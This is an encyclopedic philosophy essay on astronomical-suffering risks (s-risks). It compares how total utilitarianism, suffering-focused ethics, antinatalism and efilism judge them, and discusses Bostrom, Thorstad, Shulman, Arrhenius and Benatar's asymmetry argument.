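# Suffering-focused ethics, antinatalism and efilism on the risk of astronomical suffering

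## Astronomical suffering and the values used to judge it

An s-risk, short for "suffering risk", is a risk of severe suffering on a scale vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. Such suffering might arise if a civilisation spread through space or built very large numbers of artificial minds that can feel. Almost nobody denies that this would be terrible, but people disagree about whether anything could outweigh it and whether it is likely enough to guide what anyone does now.

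How a person judges astronomical suffering depends partly on how much weight they give to suffering. Total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of happiness minus suffering, and they count the two equally. Suffering-focused ethics is a family of views that give special priority to reducing suffering. Antinatalists hold that it is wrong to create sentient beings (beings that can feel), or humans in particular. Efilists, whose view spread from online videos by a man who calls himself Inmendham, hold that all sentient life should end because it contains suffering.

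### What counts as an s-risk

David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), defined s-risks as risks of events that bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts". They measure significance against the suffering one should expect in the future anyway, and count only the suffering that present action can affect. In an introduction to the subject, Tobias Baumann (2017) instead compared the suffering with what humanity has caused in the past. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, quotes a fuller definition from Baumann's later book *Avoiding the Worst* (2022), in which the suffering must be severe, astronomical in scale and "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far".

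The two tests can give different results. Let all the suffering in Earth's history be one unit, and suppose that someone expects the future to hold a million units that people could still influence. An event that added a hundred units would far exceed all the suffering in Earth's history, so it would meet Baumann's test. But it would equal only a hundredth of one per cent of the million units, which is hardly significant in Althaus and Gloor's sense. Baumann's test has the practical advantage that its threshold does not change when someone revises a forecast.

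Rozas (2023), in *Review of the book*, objects to this definition, pointing out that nobody can say exactly where a bad future becomes an s-risk. He also finds it too restrictive because the rise of industrial animal farming would not qualify, and he would prefer to count any possible future with substantial amounts of suffering. In another objection, he describes a universe full of beings whose lives are wonderful except for a few minutes of very mild discomfort. With enough such beings, the total discomfort would be astronomical, so a definition based on total suffering would make this pleasant future a serious s-risk. The wording that Knutsson quotes excludes this case by including the word "severe", but the threshold for an s-risk remains vague, and it is also unclear how bad an experience must be to count as severe.

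Neither definition depends on how the rest of the population fares. If 99% of a large enough population is very well off and 1% suffers greatly, that 1% will together suffer more than everything that has ever lived on Earth, and an s-risk will have come true. The proportion can be far smaller. Althaus and Gloor imagine an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10³⁵ happy ones, a ratio of one to ten billion, and they still class it as an s-risk. A total utilitarian could accept this classification and still think the future excellent.

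The most extreme case is the hell-like future, in which vast numbers of beings suffer severely with little or nothing good in their lives. Knutsson asks readers to picture a world of nothing but torment and cruelty, whose innocent victims beg for death, and then to imagine it slightly less horrible. The result is still horrible and still an s-risk. It helps to distinguish hell-like futures from mixed ones because the moral disagreement differs between them. A total utilitarian and a suffering-focused thinker will agree that a hell-like future is worse than no future at all, but they may well disagree about a mixed future in which one being in a hundred is miserable.

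The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* lists three causes of astronomical suffering: side effects of large projects, deliberate harm, and natural processes that continue without anyone's intervention.

### Extinction, existential risk and s-risk

Writers on the long-term future often fail to distinguish between human extinction, the loss of humanity's prospects, and astronomical suffering. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard account of the wider notion, existential risk. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines it as a risk that intelligent life from Earth will die out too early or permanently lose most of its potential for a desirable future.

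Bostrom divides such catastrophes into four classes, using "technological maturity" as the reference point. This is a level of productivity and control over nature close to the maximum feasible. Humanity may go extinct before reaching it, or survive but never reach it, which he calls permanent stagnation. In a "flawed realization", humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that irreparably limits it to a small part of the possible value. Finally, humanity may reach maturity with good prospects that are later ruined.

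Only one of these classes is extinction, and none requires suffering. One of Bostrom's examples of a flawed realization is a world in which machines without consciousness have replaced biological minds. That world is rich and capable, but nobody in it can enjoy the wealth or suffer. A hell-like future built by a technologically mature civilisation would fall into the same class. Althaus and Gloor criticise the concept of existential risk for grouping events that lead to vast suffering with events that merely end humanity or limit its achievements, although on many value systems extinction is far from the worst possible outcome.

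In a 2017 talk, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk as *S-risks*, Max Daniel related s-risks to existential risks. He built on Bostrom's classification of risks by scope (how many they affect) and severity (how badly they affect each one). In that classification, existential risks affect all or almost all future generations, and their severity is "crushing", meaning death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life. Daniel extended both scales. An outcome can affect sentient life throughout the universe, not only humanity's descendants, and it can be worse for the individual than death, as lifelong torture with no chance of escape arguably is. On this view, s-risks are the worst existential risks, but Daniel qualified the claim. If a quarter of the universe were full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness, some people would judge that intelligent life had fulfilled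 its potential. They would consider this outcome an s-risk but not an existential catastrophe.

The extinction of the human species is an even narrower concept. By "humanity" Bostrom means all intelligent life that originates on Earth, so descendants who no longer belonged to our species would count as survivors. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, observes that it would not be an existential catastrophe if Earth became uninhabitable while people or their relevantly similar successors lived equally well on other planets. Sentient life could also outlast every human, since wild animals would remain in many extinction scenarios, and machines that might be sentient would remain in some.

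Bostrom denies that an existential catastrophe is bad by definition, because one could be beneficial if it prevented another that was certain to happen and would have been worse.

### What is good and what one may do

An axiology is a theory of value, which ranks outcomes as better or worse. Claims about conduct concern which acts are permissible, required or wrong. Total utilitarianism in its usual form connects the two with the rule that one ought to do whatever leads to the best outcome, but many people accept a ranking of outcomes and reject this rule.

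Knutsson uses an example to show why. You are driving a badly injured person to hospital, a little less carefully than usual, because speed gives them a good chance of escaping chronic pain. The added risk to pedestrians seems justified. If you drove the same way only to make someone else's pleasure more intense, Knutsson thinks the risk would be unjustifiable, or at least more problematic. He concludes that when people have not consented to a risk of extreme suffering, it is not enough to point out that others stand to gain more. A total utilitarian will reply that a large enough pleasure would justify the second drive too. The two sides can agree on how much pleasure and pain is at stake for everyone and still disagree about what the driver may do.

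The distinction matters a great deal in discussions of extinction. Someone can believe that a universe without sentient beings would be better than the present one, but that it would be wrong to kill even one person to bring it about. An antinatalist may object to having children because a child cannot consent to the risks of life, yet have no opinion on which state of the universe is best.

The table outlines the four positions. An "empty universe" here is one with no sentient beings, however it became empty.

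| Position | What counts as bad | Can happiness make up for suffering? | An empty universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Suffering; missing happiness also lowers the total | Yes, one unit for one unit | Worth zero: worse than a future with more happiness than suffering, better than a future with less |
| Antinatalism | Bringing sentient beings, or humans in particular, into existence | Not as a justification for creating a life, though it may make an existing life worth continuing | No loss to the beings who never come to exist |
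| Efilism | Suffering in any being, and sentient life because it contains suffering | No | The goal |
| Suffering-focused ethics | Suffering above all; in the strictest versions, nothing else | Only at a higher rate than one for one or, in some versions, never | Better than a hell-like future; versions differ on how it compares with a mostly happy one |

The views in these rows conflict only in some respects. Total utilitarianism ranks all outcomes, while antinatalism is primarily a judgment about one kind of act, and a person with suffering-focused values may accept or reject it. Other positions fall between these views. The Center on Long-Term Risk guide describes one known as the Asymmetry, which holds that creating a life with more suffering than happiness is bad, while creating a life with more happiness than suffering is at best neutral. Someone who holds this view has a strong reason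 to prevent hell-like futures and little reason to fill the universe with happy beings, but need not think suffering more important than happiness among those who already exist.

### Expected value, and two questions to keep apart

The third column of the table depends on an unstated exchange rate, k, which is the number of units of happiness needed to make up for one unit of suffering. Total utilitarians set k at 1. Seeing how k matters when the future is uncertain requires expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

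Take a civilisation that can either settle a galaxy or stay at home, and let staying at home count as zero. Settlement has a 99% chance of producing 100 units of happiness and no suffering. It has a 1% chance of producing a hell-like future, with 5,000 units of suffering and no happiness. (The figures are invented.) For a total utilitarian the expected value of settlement is

0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 5,000 = 99 − 50 = +49,

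and the settlers should go. Someone with an exchange rate of 3 accepts the same forecast but multiplies the suffering by three:

99 − 3 × 50 = −51.

On that reckoning they should stay. Now go back to the exchange rate of 1 and let the chance of the hell-like future be 2% instead of 1%:

0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 5,000 = 98 − 100 = −2.

The total utilitarian now opposes settlement, though their values have not changed. Althaus and Gloor apply the general rule to efforts to prevent extinction, which they say are good by a person's own values only if the ratio of happiness to suffering that the person expects is greater than their exchange rate. With the first set of figures, the ratio is 99 to 50, or a little under 2, which is greater than an exchange rate of 1 but less than an exchange rate of 3.

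Two questions therefore recur throughout the dispute: how likely a hell-like future is, and how bad it would be compared with an empty universe and with the happy futures that one might give up to avoid it.

How bad an s-risk would be and how likely it is are separate questions. In his talk, Daniel gives a deliberately flawed argument: the best thing to do is to prevent the worst risks; s-risks are the worst risks; so the best thing to do is to prevent s-risks. "Worst" here refers only to scope and severity, so the argument ignores probability. If an s-risk had zero probability, there would be no point in working against it, however dreadful the outcome. It is also a mistake to infer that somebody concerned about s-risks must expect the future to go badly. Baumann rejects that inference in his own case, saying that he works on s-risks because he thinks reducing severe suffering is morally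 most urgent. He argues that the concern requires only a non-negligible probability of disaster, and that somebody who holds it can consistently believe that a utopian future free of suffering is also quite possible.

No one can estimate the probability of astronomical suffering from past cases, because there are none. Probability here means what Bostrom takes it to mean for existential risks, which is the degree of belief an ideally reasonable observer would have given the evidence now available. In this sense, even an empty cave is unsafe for anyone who cannot tell whether a lion lives in it. The observer's wishes affect how much it matters if there is a lion, but not whether there is one.

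In practice, estimates of how much happiness the long-term future will contain for each unit of suffering are hard to separate from moral judgements. Happiness and suffering have no natural units, so anyone who predicts ten times as much of one as of the other must first decide how much joy is as good as a given agony is bad. Althaus and Gloor therefore regard such ratios as meaningless without a stated exchange rate. Two people could agree on every event in the next billion years, give different ratios because they weigh happiness and suffering differently, and think they disagree about the facts.

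## Total utilitarianism: suffering and happiness on one scale

A short formula expresses the sum that total utilitarians want to make as large as possible. If being i experiences happiness hᵢ and suffering sᵢ over its whole life, its welfare is hᵢ − sᵢ, and the value of the world is

V = Σ (hᵢ − sᵢ),

where the sum runs over every being that ever lives, human or not. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, trace the view with some caution to Hutcheson, Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick, and they count Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer among its recent defenders. Much of its appeal is its impartiality. The same pain counts the same in anyone, wherever and whenever they live. Beings whom a choice does not affect drop out of the comparison, because they add the same amount to both sides.

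Improving a life and adding one count the same way in the formula. Tarsney and Thomas imagine ten billion people, each with a welfare of 1. Raising them all to 2 would double the total, from 10 billion to 20 billion. Leaving them as they are and adding more than about 6.7 billion people with a welfare of 1.5 would produce an even larger total. Average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by welfare per head, favours the first option however many people are added, because its average is 2 and the second option's average is always below 1.5.

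### Why an uncreated happy life counts as a loss

One objection is that nobody suffers a loss when a happy person never comes to exist. Total utilitarians answer that people judge some outcomes to be worse even though they are worse for nobody. Suppose a couple can either conceive now and have a child whose illness will make its life hard but still worth living, or wait two months and have a healthy child. If they don't wait, the sick child has not been made worse off, because waiting would have produced a different child. Most people still think the couple should wait. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* shows how one attempt to solve it leads to ranking outcomes by total welfare, no matter whose welfare it is.

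The couple will have one child either way, so the case does not settle whether more happy people are better than fewer. To argue that they are, total utilitarians can appeal to miserable lives. Almost everyone agrees that it is bad to create a being whose whole life will be agony, even though a being that is never created cannot enjoy having been spared. If a possible being's misery is a reason not to create it, total utilitarians see no ground for denying that its happiness would be a reason to create it, but antinatalists believe there is one.

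### Astronomical waste

Nick Bostrom worked out what this implies for the long-term future in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10¹³ stars. If an average star could sustain 10¹⁰ biological humans, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. Each century of delay in settling it would then mean about 10²³ fewer lives, which Bostrom rounds to 10¹⁴ lives a second. The figure is far higher if computers can run conscious minds. He assumed that the machinery around one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second and that simulating a human brain would take about 10¹⁷. The supercluster could then support 10³⁸ minds, 10²⁵ per star, and each second of delay would mean about 10²⁹ fewer lives.

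Bostrom concluded that, for a total utilitarian, safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people could realistically cause or prevent only years or decades of delay. Delaying a billion-year future by ten million years loses 1% of it, and so does a one-percentage-point rise in the chance that it never happens. He therefore reckoned that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. Later writers often use "astronomical waste" to mean the loss of the whole future rather than the loss from delay, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste*.

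Parfit had made a similar judgement without relying on astronomy. He compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with a war that kills everyone, and held that the second would be many times worse. The second war kills only another 1% of the population, but it also prevents all future lives.

Bostrom's later estimates, which Tarsney and Thomas report, were at least 10³² century-long human lives if civilisation settles the stars, or 10⁵² comparable lives in simulations. Suppose that the larger figure has only a 1% chance of being right, and that somebody can lower existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰. The expected gain is

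10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives.

Bostrom put the figure at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰, which is well below what his own figures give. With numbers this large, almost any chance of preventing extinction is worth more than anything one could do for people alive today.

The argument depends less on total utilitarianism than it seems to. Adding new lives raises average welfare when they are better off than the background population of beings whom a choice cannot affect, such as all the animals that have ever lived. If that population is large enough, the rise is roughly proportional to the number of new lives. Tarsney and Thomas infer that average utilitarians may also have to attach great importance to the scale of the future.

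### How a high risk lowers the value of reducing it

People who find the waste argument persuasive often believe that the risk of existential catastrophe is high. Toby Ord, for example, puts it at one in six by 2100. David Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that these two beliefs are in tension, even though they seem to support each other. His argument does not question total utilitarianism.

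His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, gives every century of human existence the same value v and every century the same risk of extinction r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which comes to 4v at a risk of 20% and 999v at a risk of 0.1%. Now let somebody cut this century's risk by a fraction f. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving is worth v/r, because it secures this century together with the expected value of all later ones. The gain is therefore

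f × r × v/r = f × v.

Halving the risk from 20% to 10% is worth exactly as much as halving it from 2% to 1%, because the starting level of risk cancels out of the calculation. No action confined to this century can be worth more than one century of human life. The future may be very valuable if it arrives, but in a dangerous world it probably will not last long.

Thorstad then lets the value of a century grow with time. Under linear growth, the Nth century from now is worth N times as much as the present one, and under quadratic growth, it is worth N² times as much. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

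| Risk per century | Constant value | Linear growth | Quadratic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1v | 0.5v | 4.5v |
| 2% | 0.1v | 5v | 495v |
| 0.2% | 0.1v | 50v | 49,950v |
| 0.02% | 0.1v | 500v | about 5,000,000v |

Reducing the risk is more valuable if the value of each century grows over time, especially for optimists, who think the risk is low. For someone who thinks the risk is 20% per century, the work is worth less than five centuries of value even if that growth is quadratic. Reducing the risk in all future centuries doesn't make the work enormously valuable for this pessimist either. With constant value and a 20% risk, permanently cutting the risk by a tenth is worth five ninths of v, and cutting it by nine tenths is worth 45v.

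Thorstad thinks the best way to avoid this conclusion is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that the risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the next few centuries. Using his formula with invented risk figures of 20% per century for five centuries and 0.01% per century afterwards, the future is worth about 3,280v, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 82v instead of 0.1v. Thorstad doubts that the evidence supports such a steep and lasting fall. Without one, these values are not astronomical if the present risk is high.

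His models treat every catastrophe as extinction and every surviving century as good, so they do not directly address astronomical suffering. But similar reasoning would limit the expected suffering in a hell-like future if its civilisation had a 20% risk of collapse each century. The limit would not apply to a tyranny or machine system stable enough to last a billion years.

### Futures worse than extinction

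Total utilitarianism gives survival no value in itself. An empty universe counts as zero, so a total utilitarian should prefer it to any future with more suffering than happiness. The enormous populations that make extinction seem so great a loss could make such a future just as bad. If 10⁵² lives each contained slightly more suffering than happiness, preventing them would be as important as securing 10⁵² lives in which happiness exceeded suffering by the same amount. Total utilitarians who prioritise preventing extinction therefore rely on a forecast that the future will be good on balance.

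Human experience at the extremes gives little support for that forecast. Few people would agree to burn for an hour in return for an hour of the greatest pleasure they have known. If the worst suffering is more intense than the best happiness, a future with equal time at both extremes would have a negative total even at an exchange rate of 1.

### The symmetry argument

Carl Shulman argued that human experience is a poor guide here. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, considered computing hardware designed to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, which he called hedonium, and its counterpart for pain, dolorium. Life on Earth uses a minute part of the Sun's output, and only a little of that powers nervous systems. A civilisation that devoted even a modest share of a galaxy to either substance would produce so much pleasure or pain that ordinary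 human and animal lives would hardly affect the total. If H is the pleasure that hedonium yields per unit of energy and D the pain that dolorium yields, then the net value of settling a galaxy is roughly

(energy spent on hedonium × H) − (energy spent on dolorium × D).

Shulman expects H = D by default. Evolution made deadly injury hurt more than sex pleases because death reduces an animal's reproductive success far more than one mating increases it. That explains why human feeling is lopsided, but it doesn't constrain a mind that wasn't designed to reproduce. If intense feeling requires memory, reflection and links to decision-making, then intense pleasure and intense pain require them equally. If H = D, the total is positive whenever a civilisation makes more hedonium than dolorium, and Shulman thinks even quite weak benevolence could ensure this.

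In the comments on the post, the writer Gwern Branwen objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so pleasure may take more order, and hence more energy, to create and maintain than pain. Shulman replied that evolution linked pain to malfunction, and that designers of artificial minds need not copy the link. But according to another comment, satisfying a mind that has goals for the outside world and true information about it requires putting that world in order, which takes a lot of resources. The symmetry between pleasure and pain is therefore most plausible for minds cut off from their surroundings.

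Even if H equals D, the quantities of hedonium and dolorium may not be independent. One commenter suggested that hedonium would be most common where powerful groups cared about pleasure, and that their rivals would have a motive to extort resources from them by threatening to create dolorium.

Other critics doubt that the scale has a positive half to match the negative one. Magnus Vinding (2022), in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection*, points to views on which people mainly seek relief from needs and desires. On those views there may be nothing better than perfect contentment, and so no super-pleasure for an engineer to aim at. Shulman's argument removes one reason to think that suffering must reach greater extremes than happiness, namely the evidence from evolved animals. It cannot show that the two extremes are equal, because nobody has built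 either kind of hardware or knows what would make it feel anything.

### The problem of units

It is also hard to say what H = D means. In a reply to Shulman, Knutsson (2017) asks whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient. One could name a unit of each, the "fearon" and the "pridon", and ask how many of each a joule produces, but nobody could answer without knowing what counts as one unit of either. Knutsson thinks the same may be true of pleasure and pain.

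One proposed unit is the just noticeable difference, the smallest change in pleasure or pain that a subject can detect. This unit makes some sense for moderate human feelings, but much less for fish, and even less for future hardware. Knutsson observes that building a machine to produce as many such differences as possible might also seem like cheating, because the machine could register enormous numbers of them without seeming to suffer very badly. He adds that H = D compares only sums, so the sums per joule could be equal even if the pain were far more intense than any pleasure, as long as the pleasure came as a larger number of milder experiences.

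Shulman's own suggestions were to look at the choices agents make and at the number of neurons, or their equivalents, involved in an experience. Choices can be used to define one unit of pleasure as the amount someone would accept in return for one unit of pain. But the exchange rate is then 1 by definition, so it no longer separates total utilitarians from anyone else. They would still disagree about how many years of joy would make up for a day of torture. Neuron counts avoid this circularity, but using them requires assuming that equal amounts of brain activity produce equal amounts of feeling.

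Moen (2013) argues in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a single dimension along which experiences vary, much as hot and cold are. If he is right, it makes sense to place them on one scale, as total utilitarians do. They still need a way to tell when a pleasure is as far above the neutral point as a given pain is below it, and there is no agreed method. They can do without precision only where one side clearly predominates, as in a hell-like future.

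### The very repugnant conclusion

If happiness and suffering can be measured in common units, total utilitarianism implies what Parfit named the repugnant conclusion. For any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, there is a better, much larger population in which every life is barely worth living. In 2003, Gustaf Arrhenius described a very repugnant conclusion, in which the larger population also contains any number of people in torment and is still better than the population with excellent lives. Arrhenius (2011), in *The impossibility of a satisfactory population ethics*, notes that avoiding the very repugnant conclusion is a weaker demand on a theory than avoiding the ordinary one, and a philosopher who accepts Parfit's version may still reject this one.

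The arithmetic is short. Let world A contain ten billion people with a welfare of 100, a total of 10¹². World B contains a trillion people with a welfare of −100, a total of −10¹⁴, together with n people with a welfare of 0.01. World B is better as soon as

0.01 × n > 10¹⁴ + 10¹², that is, n > 1.01 × 10¹⁶.

Under total utilitarianism, enough barely good lives can outweigh the suffering of any number of victims, however badly they suffer. Ajantaival (2022) draws out two further consequences in *Minimalist extended very repugnant conclusions are the least repugnant*. First, the barely good lives can contain unbearable suffering, because a life with slightly more bliss than unbearable suffering has the same total as a mild, barely good life. Second, the benefits can go to people who already exist. In a case he calls "Creating hell to please the blissful", a very happy population becomes even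 happier in exchange for adding the worst possible lives. Total utilitarianism implies that this is an improvement if the happy population is large enough.

Utilitarians have several replies. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, points out that the total view need not recommend the largest possible population in practice, since adding people without securing good lives for them may well lower the total. Likewise, turning the trillion victims of world B into happy people would raise the total, so the view favours world B only when no such option is available. This offers some reassurance about policy, but it does not make the ranking of A and B easier to accept.

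Another reply is that the intuition may be unreliable. People may picture a life barely worth living as wretched, although by hypothesis it is good for the person who lives it, and nobody can picture 10¹⁶ of anything. The point about wretchedness helps more with Parfit's case than with Arrhenius's, because the victims in Arrhenius's case suffer just as much however good the marginal lives are. Some utilitarians accept the conclusion. Parfit's version has lost some of its force as a reason to reject a theory. In Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021), *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?*, 29 authors agreed that a theory of population need not avoid it, though some of them think it true and others are unsure.

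Defenders also argue that rival theories fare no better. In *Repugnant conclusions*, Spears and Budolfson (2021) point out that earlier work compared populations as if nobody else existed, whereas every real choice leaves some people unaffected, including at least the dead. In their example, ten people with a welfare of −10 exist whatever happens, and one can add either ten people with a welfare of 9 or 10,000 people with a welfare of one millionth. Adding the ten brings the average to −0.5 and adding the 10,000 brings it to about −0.01, so average utilitarianism prefers the 10,000 barely good lives. Total utilitarianism prefers the ten excellent ones. Spears and Budolfson prove that average utilitarianism and many other rivals imply the very repugnant conclusion when the comparison can include unaffected people.

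Critical-level utilitarianism escapes that theorem by subtracting a fixed amount from each person's welfare before adding, so that only lives above that level improve the world. Michael Huemer's *In Defense of Repugnance* points out that this can make a world of torture better than a world of slightly good lives. With a critical level of 5, a million people tortured at −100 contribute −105 million, while a billion people with slightly good lives at +1 contribute −4 billion. Huemer finds this result much more absurd than the repugnant conclusion.

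These results show that total utilitarianism is not the only theory with repugnant implications, and that any theory which adds up benefits and harms across people will conflict with common intuition somewhere. They do not make the very repugnant conclusion true. An average utilitarian could also reject Spears and Budolfson's premise that unaffected people are irrelevant to how repugnant a choice is. Ajantaival objects that their survey omits theories on which only removing suffering and other bad things makes a world better. He concedes that some of these theories would justify adding terrible lives to reduce the suffering of enough others very slightly. Unlike total utilitarianism, though, they would never justify adding such lives to give extra pleasure to people who are already well off.

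## Antinatalism: why creating a life is held to be wrong

Antinatalists agree with total utilitarians that a possible child's misery is a reason not to create the child, but they deny that its happiness would be a reason to create it. The most influential argument for treating the two differently comes from the South African philosopher David Benatar. In *Better Never to Have Been*, Benatar (2006) argued that coming into existence is always a serious harm, that it is always wrong to have children, that it is wrong not to abort a fetus in the earlier stages of pregnancy, and that it would be better if people stopped having children and humanity died out.

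People have used the word "antinatalism" both for the claim about value, that it is better never to come into existence, and for the claim about conduct, that creating new people is wrong. Benatar, in *Every Conceivable Harm*, a 2012 reply to his critics, reserves it for the claim about conduct. The claim about value is one way of reaching that conclusion, but there are others. Somebody might oppose having children because humans are so destructive, however good the children's own lives would be. The scope of the claim also varies. Häyry and Sukenick (2024), in *Antinatalism, Extinction, and the End of Procreative Self-Corruption*, note that Benatar knows his arguments apply to other animals too, so in its wider form antinatalism holds that it is wrong to create any being that can feel. They would exclude from antinatalism policies that discourage births only among the poor or in crowded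 countries, which they call "selective pronatalism".

### The asymmetry between pain and pleasure

Benatar compares a scenario in which a person, X, exists with one in which X never exists. The comparison has four cells.

| | X exists | X never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | (1) Present: bad | (3) Absent: good, even though nobody enjoys the absence |
| Pleasure | (2) Present: good | (4) Absent: not bad, because nobody misses it |

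The verdicts in the right-hand column are comparative. Benatar agrees that an absent experience has no value in itself. "Good" in cell 3 means better than cell 1, judged by the interests X would have if X existed. "Not bad" in cell 4 means no worse than cell 2.

In the top row, never existing has an advantage over existing. In the bottom row, existing has no advantage over never existing, although pleasure is good for anyone who does exist. Existing is therefore worse, and coming into existence is a harm. The amounts of pain and pleasure make no difference to this result. Coming into existence would still be a harm, though a tiny one, for someone who had eighty years of bliss and a single pinprick. It would not be a harm only if the life contained no pain at all, and nobody has such a life.

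The argument depends on cell 4, because a total utilitarian would say that missing pleasure is worse than pleasure. Benatar regards the asymmetry as a fundamental moral truth, but he also argues that it best explains four judgements that most people accept. First, people have a duty not to create someone who would be miserable, but no duty to create someone who would be happy. Second, it is odd to have a child for that child's own benefit, but not odd to refrain because the child would suffer. Third, parents can regret creating a suffering child for that child's sake, but nobody can regret failing to create a happy child for that child's sake. Fourth, we are rightly sad about people who suffer in distant places, but we need not mourn the happy people who are missing from uninhabited planets. This last judgement contradicts Bostrom's astronomical waste argument, which treats every star without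 people as an enormous loss.

That conflict comes from two ways of understanding the claim that pleasure is intrinsically good. The claim may mean that it is good for sentient beings to have pleasure, or that it is good for there to be sentient beings who have it. Benatar accepts only the first. He invents "shmersons", beings who would get a great deal of pleasure from putting their fingers in their ears, and finds it bizarre to think the world is worse because they don't exist. A total utilitarian can reply that the pleasure would be real even though the example is silly. The total utilitarian can also ask why only the shmersons' pain should count, since Benatar would agree that their absence was good if they would have lived in agony.

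### Objections to the asymmetry

David Boonin tried to explain the four judgements while treating pain and pleasure alike. On his account, absent pain is better than pain if its absence better serves a possible person's interests, and absent pleasure is worse than pleasure if the presence of pleasure better serves them. He adds that, other things being equal, it is wrong to make a choice that results in there being an actual person for whom the choice made things worse. Creating a miserable child breaks this rule because the child exists and suffers, but failing to create a happy child does not, because there is no child to be worse off. The rule therefore allows a couple to have what Boonin calls the Lucky Child, whose life contains a million units of pleasure and only a hundred of pain.

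Benatar answers that we cannot tell whether a possible child's interests are "better served" by existing unless we already know which lives are worth starting, which is the question in dispute. He also points out that only one of the four judgements concerns duty. If happy people on a distant planet would have been an improvement, there is reason to regret their absence even though nobody did anything wrong, so Boonin's rule cannot explain why we don't regret it. Finally, he asks why the rule should consider people for whom a choice makes things worse but ignore those for whom it makes things better. If the reason is that avoiding harm matters more than giving benefits, at least when creating people, that also leads to antinatalism, given how much harm a life contains.

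The objection about regret damages Boonin's argument most, but only for people who don't think a lifeless galaxy is a pity. Anyone who does think so can keep Boonin's rule and give up little. The circularity objection shows that Boonin has not refuted cell 4, but it doesn't show that cell 4 is right.

Other critics accept the four cells but deny that the conclusion follows. Draper (2023) argues in *Benatar and Beyond* that the asymmetry is real but does not show that it is better never to have been. Thaddeus Metz argued that one would first need to know how much good and bad a life contains. The Lucky Child must undergo a hundred units of pain to have a million units of pleasure, and it seems arbitrary to compare pain with no pain, and pleasure with no pleasure, without comparing the pain with the pleasure.

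Benatar illustrates his reasoning with two people, Sick and Healthy. Sick often falls ill but recovers quickly, while Healthy cannot recover quickly but never falls ill. Quick recovery is good for Sick, but it gives Sick no advantage over Healthy, who is no worse off without it. Skott Brill objected that quick recovery is valuable only as a remedy for illness, whereas pleasure is good in itself. Benatar replied that the analogy needs only a good whose absence deprives nobody, and that his argument does not depend on the analogy. But Brill's objection does expose a gap, because quick recovery can at best bring Sick back to where Healthy already is, and it is not obvious that pleasure only brings people back to where they would have been had they never existed.

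Painless lives create another difficulty. The philosopher Campbell Brown quotes Benatar's statement that such a life "is neither a harm nor a benefit" and that we should be indifferent between living it and never existing. If a painless life with a single mild pleasure and a painless life with a century of joy are each exactly as good as never existing, they are as good as each other, which is absurd. Benatar warns against assigning a value of zero to cell 4, because that would already make pleasure an advantage, but this problem arises without any numbers. He could say instead that a painless life and never existing are too different to rank. But then adding a pinprick to the century of joy need not make that life worse than never existing, because making one of two hard-to-rank things very slightly worse usually leaves them hard to rank. The asymmetry may explain why nobody owes a possible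 child a happy life, but it does not establish that every life harms the person who lives it.

### Whether lives are worse than people think

Benatar says that the asymmetry argument, even if it works, does not show how great the harm is. His second argument, which he thinks could also stand on its own, addresses this by examining the quality of human life. He first gives three reasons to distrust what people say about their own lives. People have an optimism bias, which psychologists also call Pollyannaism. They remember pleasant experiences disproportionately and expect the future to go better than it does. They also adapt to misfortune, so their ratings of their lives dip after something bad happens and then return almost to the old level even if nothing has improved. Finally, they judge their lives by comparison with other people's, so they tend to overlook any harm that affects everybody.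 Benatar concludes that pain, illness, frustration and the shortness of life make most lives much worse than people suppose.

Brooke Alan Trisel objected that much of the evidence for an optimism bias comes from American students, and that some research has not found it in other cultures. Benatar cites a review by Margaret Matlin and David Stang that covered other groups, including children and mill workers. They found that the share of experiences people perceived as pleasant was remarkably constant across groups, with one exception. Benatar adds that the studies Trisel relied on measured only expectations about the future, so their Japanese subjects might still have remembered the past too fondly.

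Saul Smilansky defended people's reports on different grounds. He argued that the societies that report the most happiness are mostly the ones where one would expect to find it, which suggests that the reports reflect something real. Benatar replies that the reports could reflect something real and still be too high everywhere. If people in every country added two points out of ten to an accurate score, the order of the countries would not change.

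That is a good reply, but it also shows that Benatar needs more than evidence of bias, which cannot locate the neutral point between good and bad lives. Even if a life rated at 8 is really a 6, whether it is bad depends on where that point lies. Benatar measures lives against the best that is logically possible, even if the laws of nature rule it out. When Trisel called perfection an inappropriate standard, Benatar compared it to marking an essay out of 100, where the pass mark can be well below full marks. The pass mark can be higher for lives worth starting than for lives worth continuing, but a shortfall from 100 does not show that a life has failed either test. Benatar relies on the asymmetry again when he suggests that only a perfect life would be worth starting, in the sense of not being a harm at all.

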